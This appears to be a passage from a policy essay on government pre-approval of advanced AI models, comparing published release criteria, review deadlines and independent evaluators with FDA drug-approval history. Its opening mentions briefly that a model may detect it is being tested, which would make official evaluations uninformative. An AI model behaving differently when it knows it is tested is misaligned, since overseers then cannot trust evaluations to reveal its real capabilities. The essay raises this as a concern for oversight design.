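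Government reviewers would face the same technical limits as everyone else. If a model detects that it is being tested, an official who runs the same tests as the developer learns no more than the developer did. An agency would need enough staff and access to design better tests. Otherwise, its approval would mainly shift blame from the developer to the agency.

### Would published criteria answer both sides?

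Critics of pre-approval complain that officials decide by an unclear standard, and its supporters complain that companies do. A published standard would help with both complaints, though not equally.

Publishing the threshold would help most with secrecy. The government has a good reason to classify its test tasks, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them, but it can do that without hiding the threshold. OpenAI published a written definition of Critical hacking ability without publishing every test it used. Officials could do the same, and also state which agencies will see the model, how long they will have, and which findings would lead to a restriction.

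Published criteria would limit political favouritism without ending it. Security experts complained in June that the order against Fable 5 left out a comparable OpenAI product. With a public threshold, the government would have had to explain why one model met it and the other didn't. Officials can still depart from a public standard, as the FDA arguably did when it approved Aduhelm against its advisers' judgement. But the advisers had voted in public, so everyone could see that the agency had departed from their advice, and Medicare could decide for itself whether to pay for the drug.

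Criteria don't reduce delay unless they come with a deadline and a rule for what happens when officials miss it. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling its drug if officials missed the deadline, but since 1962 it has had to keep waiting. The 1938 rule makes sense for a modest update to a hosted model, because the developer can switch the update off if officials finish late and find a fault. The 1962 rule is safer for open weights with a new dangerous ability. Under either rule, officials should be able to take a short extension. Otherwise they have to choose between approving immediately and starting again, which may have led to worse decisions at the FDA.

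Publishing the criteria alone would do the least for people who want an outside judge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been public for years, but OpenAI still decides whether its models meet it. To answer the complaint of those who want an outside judge, someone outside the company has to apply the criteria and be able to stop a release, or at least publish a finding before it.

The standard would also have to cover inconclusive tests. When Apollo could not assess Claude Opus 4.6 without new experiments, Anthropic released the model on schedule. A drug company in that position would have had to run the experiments first. Anthropic's choice is easy to defend for a small improvement on a model already in use. But a published rule should put the burden of proof on the developer of the first model that can break into well-defended systems on its own, because someone may use the model in an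 attack before the experiments are finished.
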